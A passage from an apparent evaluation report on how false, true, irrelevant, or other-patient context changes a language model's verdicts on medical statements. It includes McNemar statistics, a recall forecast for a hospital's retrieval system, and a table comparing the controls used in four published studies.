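The content of the relevant text mattered far more. Of the 400 verdicts, 288 were right with irrelevant text, 342 with true context and 172 with false context. True context corrected a net 54 of the 112 wrong verdicts (48%), while false context made a net 116 of the 288 right verdicts wrong (40%). Uptake of the false text was 57%, but 28% of verdicts would have agreed with it anyway. The model followed false text nearly as readily as true text, so adoption describes it best of the three positions.

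Labelling a record as another patient's helped only partly. On the false statements, the verdicts compare with those after irrelevant text as follows.

| | Rejected with the other patient's record | Accepted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected with irrelevant text | 108 | 42 |
| Accepted with irrelevant text | 10 | 40 |

The McNemar statistic is (42 − 10)² / 52, or 19.7, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Recall fell by 16 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 23. False context lowered recall by 33 points, so the label removed about half of that loss.

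The hospital wants to know whether to switch on its search program. Reviewers label a sample of what the program retrieves and find that 60% of the passages are true and relevant, 15% are irrelevant, 20% come from other patients and 5% are false. The expected recall is

(0.60 × 89%) + (0.15 × 75%) + (0.20 × 59%) + (0.05 × 42%) = 79%.

The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 26%. Balanced accuracy would be about 76%, a gain of less than 4 points with the real search, compared with 13 points with oracle context. If the search found the right passage in the cases where it now returns another patient's record, recall would rise to 85% and the false-alarm rate would fall to 22%. The hospital should fix the search before it pays for a better model.

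This forecast assumes that retrieved passages affect the model the same way the prepared ones did, and that the search doesn't fail mainly on the hardest statements. Running the actual search on the same 400 statements would test both assumptions.

Other researchers could check all of this from one file with a row for each verdict. Each row would give the patient's study number, the statement and its label, the condition, the run, the added text, the verdict and the model's confidence. From these, researchers could calculate recall, false alarms, flips in both directions and uptake, as well as other measures that the evaluator didn't think of.

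### Controls in four published studies

None of the four studies below reports a condition with irrelevant text of equal length, or a run that omits the question or image to check whether the remaining input gives away the answer. They differ in their other controls.

| Control | Pandit and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Linzmayer and Elhadad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge an answer | Judge a statement | Choose an option | Choose an option |
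| No-context condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True context alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| False context alone | No | Perhaps, in rationales | Yes | Yes |
| Another patient's record | No | Yes, mixed with documents | No | No |
| Claimed source | Not varied | Not varied | Rotated on 600 questions | Matched within each question |
| Tested models that helped build the items | Four | GPT-4o, as translator | None, but two from the generator's family | None |
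| Repeats | Six smaller rebuilt versions | None reported | Reruns of 600 questions | Up to ten runs without context, one model |
| Paired results | No | No | Flip rates | Differences with intervals |
| Option to abstain | Yes | No | No | No |

Pairing, which means using the same questions in every condition, makes it possible to measure small differences between conditions. Linzmayer and Elhadad used the same 8,627 questions throughout. For GPT-5.4, the gap in uptake between false assertions and false clinical claims has a narrow 95% interval of 26.1 to 28.2 points. With true sentences, the difference was only 3.3 points, but pairing makes it clear.

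The two studies that ask models to judge statements or answers don't clearly document a condition in which the only added context is false. The other two have this condition, but they ask models to choose an answer, so they can't measure false alarms. None of these studies therefore shows how a false but relevant text changes a model's ability to tell true medical statements from false ones.

Researchers who follow MI-CLEAR-LLM, a 2024 checklist for studies of language models' accuracy in health care, report the exact wording of their prompts, how they handled random variation in the output, and whether they put questions to the model in separate sessions. Readers can use these details to see what the model had in its input, but a study could report all of them without ever running the same items with no context.
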